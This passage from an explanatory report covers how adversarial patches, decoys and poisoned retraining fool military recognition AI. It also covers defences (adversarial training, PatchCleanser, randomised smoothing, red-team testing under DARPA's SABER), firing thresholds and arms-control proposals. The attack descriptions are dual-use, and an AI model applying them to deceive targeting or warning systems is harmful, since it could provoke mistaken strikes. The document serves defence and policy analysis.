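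Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but a patch that makes a truck's label flicker could cause the same failure. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a continuous record of every object, even when the object's label changes. Uber later made a similar change, which accident investigators said would have prevented the collision. But mistakes then last longer. If the software attaches a launcher's record to a decoy that leaves the same tunnel, it may keep following the decoy with growing confidence.

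Patches are sensitive to size as well, and RAND's printed ones stopped disturbing the detectors once the drone flew above about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving each picture to several models that work at different scales, and calling in a person when they disagree. This takes computing power that a cheap drone may not have. They also suggest an alternative that needs less computing power, a single model that recognises vehicles from very few pixels, which forces the attacker to print an enormous patch. But so few pixels show less of the detail that separates a dummy from a launcher, so the model may be easier to fool with decoys.

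### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial training* puts attacked images into the training itself. For each picture x with correct label y, a program finds the most damaging change δ within the budget ε, then adjusts the model's internal numbers w to reduce the resulting error:

minimise over w the average of [ max L( f(x + δ; w), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In 2018 Madry and colleagues tried adversarial training on the same set of tiny everyday photographs that RAND later used. An ordinary model labelled 95 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but fewer than 4 per cent under a strong attack. The adversarially trained model scored 46 per cent under attack, though its accuracy on unaltered pictures was eight points lower, at 87 per cent. By 2024 the best models reached about 74 per cent under attack. These are real gains, but they concern small changes to image files.

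Training a detector to handle one known trick is easier. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after retraining on images with reflectors. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys also give the defender examples to train on. Successful concealment provides no such examples, because nobody knows that the image contains a hidden truck.

RAND also tested two ways to limit the damage if an opponent steals a model. The first was to train several models on separate parts of the data and replace the stolen one with a spare. Models trained on a third of the data were weaker, and an attacker who knew nothing about them cut their accuracy to between 10 and 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a model trained on all the data. The second was to shuffle each picture's pixels in a secret way before the model processed them. This made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's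 accuracy by 20 per cent.

### Finding a patch, or proving that it cannot matter

A separate program can look for signs of tampering and mask the suspicious area. RAND's analysis of voice recordings suggests that such detection works best against crude methods. When the researchers plotted basic properties of the clips, those with static, a lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed distinct groups, while those with the computed disturbance were much harder to pick out. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten, partly by tailoring their attacks to the detectors.

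*Certified defences* avoid this contest by proving that no attack of a stated size can change the model's answer. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, covers parts of a picture with blank squares, placed so that at least one will hide an attacker's patch of up to a chosen size. If the model labels the picture correctly under every pair of squares, no such patch can change the final label. The method gave this guarantee for 62 per cent of pictures in a large public test, against square patches covering 2 per cent of the image.

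The guarantee does not apply to larger patches, and the model has to process each picture many times. Most of those pictures showed one large object. In a drone's view, a truck may be only slightly bigger than the patch on its roof, so a square that covers the patch may also cover the truck.

*Randomised smoothing* suits a different kind of attack, in which small changes are spread over the picture. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common label. If a share p of the copies gets that label and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

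R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p at 0.9, R is 0.32. A decal 36 pixels across that shifts each colour value by 0.3 has a size of about 19, nearly 60 times the limit. The proof is sound, but it does not cover anything one could print and see from the air.

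### When the software answers "unknown"

A recognition model can also return no label when its score is low or the object is unlike its training data. This helps with striped trucks and other unfamiliar objects if someone looks at the rejected pictures.

Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 objects, including 10 launchers that all carry adversarial patches. A filter marks 80 per cent of the patched launchers as suspicious, along with 2 per cent of everything else. If the system discards suspicious pictures, it loses eight of the ten launchers, and the attacker succeeds because the filter detected the patches. If it sends those pictures to an analyst instead, the analyst has a manageable 28 or so extra to check. The attacker could then stick cheap posters on 500 civilian cars and raise the number of pictures to check to more than 400.

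Rejecting unfamiliar readings is most dangerous in a warning system, where a strange reading may be the first sign of an attack with a new weapon. A reading marked "unknown" should therefore prompt another look and never count as "harmless". Looking again still takes time, during which the weapon keeps moving.

### GARD, SABER and the rules for testing

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these problems. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) developed defences and shared tools for testing them, and in 2024 it handed its work to the Pentagon's AI office. Its successor in practice, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete systems. DARPA concedes that researchers have demonstrated attacks mostly in laboratories, where they had full control of the data and access to the model, so the findings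 may not show what would work in a real operation.

DARPA's SABER program will use a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years (ExecutiveGov, *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*). In February 2026 DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop techniques and tools for the work (Military Aerospace, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). No results appear to be public yet.

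DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the programme leaves out language models, although armed forces now use them when nominating targets. The red team may tamper with the computer that runs a model as well as with its inputs. It is less clear how much the team will use ordinary dummies, which have worked better in the field than computed patterns.

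The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and for new tests after software changes. But it sets no minimum number of decoys or false tracks, so a weapon could pass after facing very few. The directive was apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan argued for updating its definitions instead of overhauling them.

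Other decisions in 2026 favoured speed. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes a push to set up the command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Anti-drone weapons face more decoys than almost any others, and realistic trials take time to arrange, so faster approval could weaken testing, though it need not.

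A good test would include the operators and mix real vehicles, dummies, computed patterns and plain posters of the same size. The posters are needed because Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the raw effect on detectors comes from having any object stuck on a vehicle. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a trick works less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials in which it never works, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those trials cover only one trick, and an enemy will look for one that the testers did not try.

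### Rules for crews

No technical defence stops every deception, so much depends on what crews do with a doubtful report. A rule could require them to confirm it with a different kind of sensor before firing, for example by checking a radar track with a camera. This would defeat many radar decoys. In a real attack, though, the camera may be unable to see through cloud, or the enemy may have destroyed it. If the rule allows no exceptions, a single failed sensor can keep a battery from firing.

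A slower response in peacetime gives people time to find the missing message or call the aircraft. But a minute's delay lets a propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour travel 3 kilometres, and a cruise missile flying at a kilometre a second travel 60. By Sanaullah's account, Pakistan's officers had less than a minute to judge the missile approaching Nur Khan. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think, so automation might offset some of the delay. Responding slowly still favours an attacker who strikes without warning, as in the attack on the USS Stark, so it is safest for a state that can absorb a first strike and retaliate.

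Forces could also set separate alarm thresholds for defence and attack. Under the earlier rule, a crew should fire when the probability that the target is real exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm of a wrong shot and M is the harm of letting a real target go. For an interceptor fired at an uncrewed drone, F might be a tenth of M, and the threshold would be about 9 per cent. For a strike on a suspected launcher across a border, a mistake could start a war, so F might be nine times M and the threshold would be 90 per cent.

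The high threshold lets a real launcher escape when the evidence makes it only 80 per cent likely to be real, while the low one lets decoys use up interceptors. The low threshold is also acceptable only if nobody is aboard the target, and some decoys return the radar echo of a crewed aircraft. An air-defence crew that learns to treat such echoes as probable decoys may hesitate when a real bomber comes.

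Quick retraining needs its own safeguards because the enemy may have staged the new pictures. Developers can keep a set of images whose labels they have confirmed independently, reject any update that does worse on it, and keep the previous model ready. They can also limit how many training pictures come from a single place or source. Zhang and colleagues also want people to monitor models for patterns of failure.

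These checks take time. In the earlier example, retraining took 20 days and repainting 10, so new paint protected the trucks 67 per cent of the time. If the safeguards add five days to retraining, that share rises to 71 per cent. The delay seems worthwhile if it avoids a model that has learned to recognise launchers by the creases in inflatable decoys, unless a real attack comes during those five days.

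### Hotlines and military promises

A government that has fired by mistake needs a way to say so quickly. India and Pakistan arranged their 2025 ceasefire over a military hotline, but a hotline does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and acknowledged it publicly two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

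Advance notice can prevent false alarms. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' warning of ballistic missile tests, though the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Notice works only if it reaches the people watching the radar, which it failed to do before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. It can also help an attacker, because a government that has been told about an exercise may dismiss real preparations for an attack as part of it.

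Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It commits them politically, not legally, to testing military AI, training its users and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia has joined. Such promises may improve how the signatories use military AI, but they give an opponent no way to check how a warning system works.

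In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches by itself, but the person deciding could still be shown false data, and the statement doesn't provide for inspections. Horowitz warns that states afraid of losing their weapons in a sudden attack may also refuse to join such a commitment, because an automatic response protects them if the attack kills their leaders.

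Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. States would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and would have a forum for explaining accidents. The 1972 agreement barred ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, so a new one could plausibly bar false radar tracks that imitate an attack.

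Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and expects a new one to work best in peacetime. Outsiders can't see how autonomous a weapon is, and a state can't easily prove that a software error was an accident. If it shared enough data to prove this, it might show its opponent how to deceive the system next time.

### What the UN talks decided in 2026

The broadest negotiations concern lethal autonomous weapons in general and take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified. On 4 September 2026, its expert group reached consensus on elements for a possible agreement. They include human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement that a weapon's effects can be understood in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and major changes at the last minute, according to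 the transcript of the United Nations' preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the full conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A proposal by seven countries to start formal negotiations failed. Decisions require consensus, so any one state can block them.

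Even with a binding text, protection against deception would depend on the details. An earlier draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), called for states to test these weapons and to review the legality of modifications with a "significant impact" on how they identify targets. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, wanted to drop the word "significant" and cautioned about testing based on "realistic simulations". A simulation contains only the tricks its designers thought of. However, a full review of every modification could slow the retraining that corrects a newly discovered weakness.

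### Could states spare nuclear warning sensors?

A narrower agreement might protect only the satellites and radars that warn of nuclear attack. Neither side gains if its rival wrongly believes that missiles are coming. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war is a useful precedent. It required each country to notify the other immediately if it detected unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, that could create a risk of nuclear war.

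The sensors would be hard to define. Many also serve conventional forces, so a promise not to interfere with them would mean giving up a way to protect aircraft or ships in a conventional war. Governments could exchange lists of protected sensors, much as India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites every January, but an attacker could use the lists to choose its first targets. States would also want to keep hiding their launchers from satellites, and some nuclear missiles carry decoys to confuse missile-defence radars. The ban would therefore have to prohibit false signs of attack while still allowing some kinds of concealment.

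Inspectors could not verify an agreement against deceiving warning radars by counting equipment, since the same transmitter can jam a battlefield radar or, with a software change, feed false echoes to a warning radar. They would have to investigate incidents, and false echoes leave no physical evidence. To support an accusation, the victim would need to release recordings that reveal what its radar can and cannot detect. The accused state might truthfully blame a third party, which would be no easier to identify than whoever forged the warship tracks of 2020 and 2021.

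A state planning a first strike would break an agreement to leave the other side's warning sensors alone. The agreement could still discourage smaller operations, such as a probe that makes a warning radar respond, and give officers a reason to call the other side before assuming the worst. But it would also make any interference look more like the start of a nuclear attack, even if the interference came from someone who never signed.
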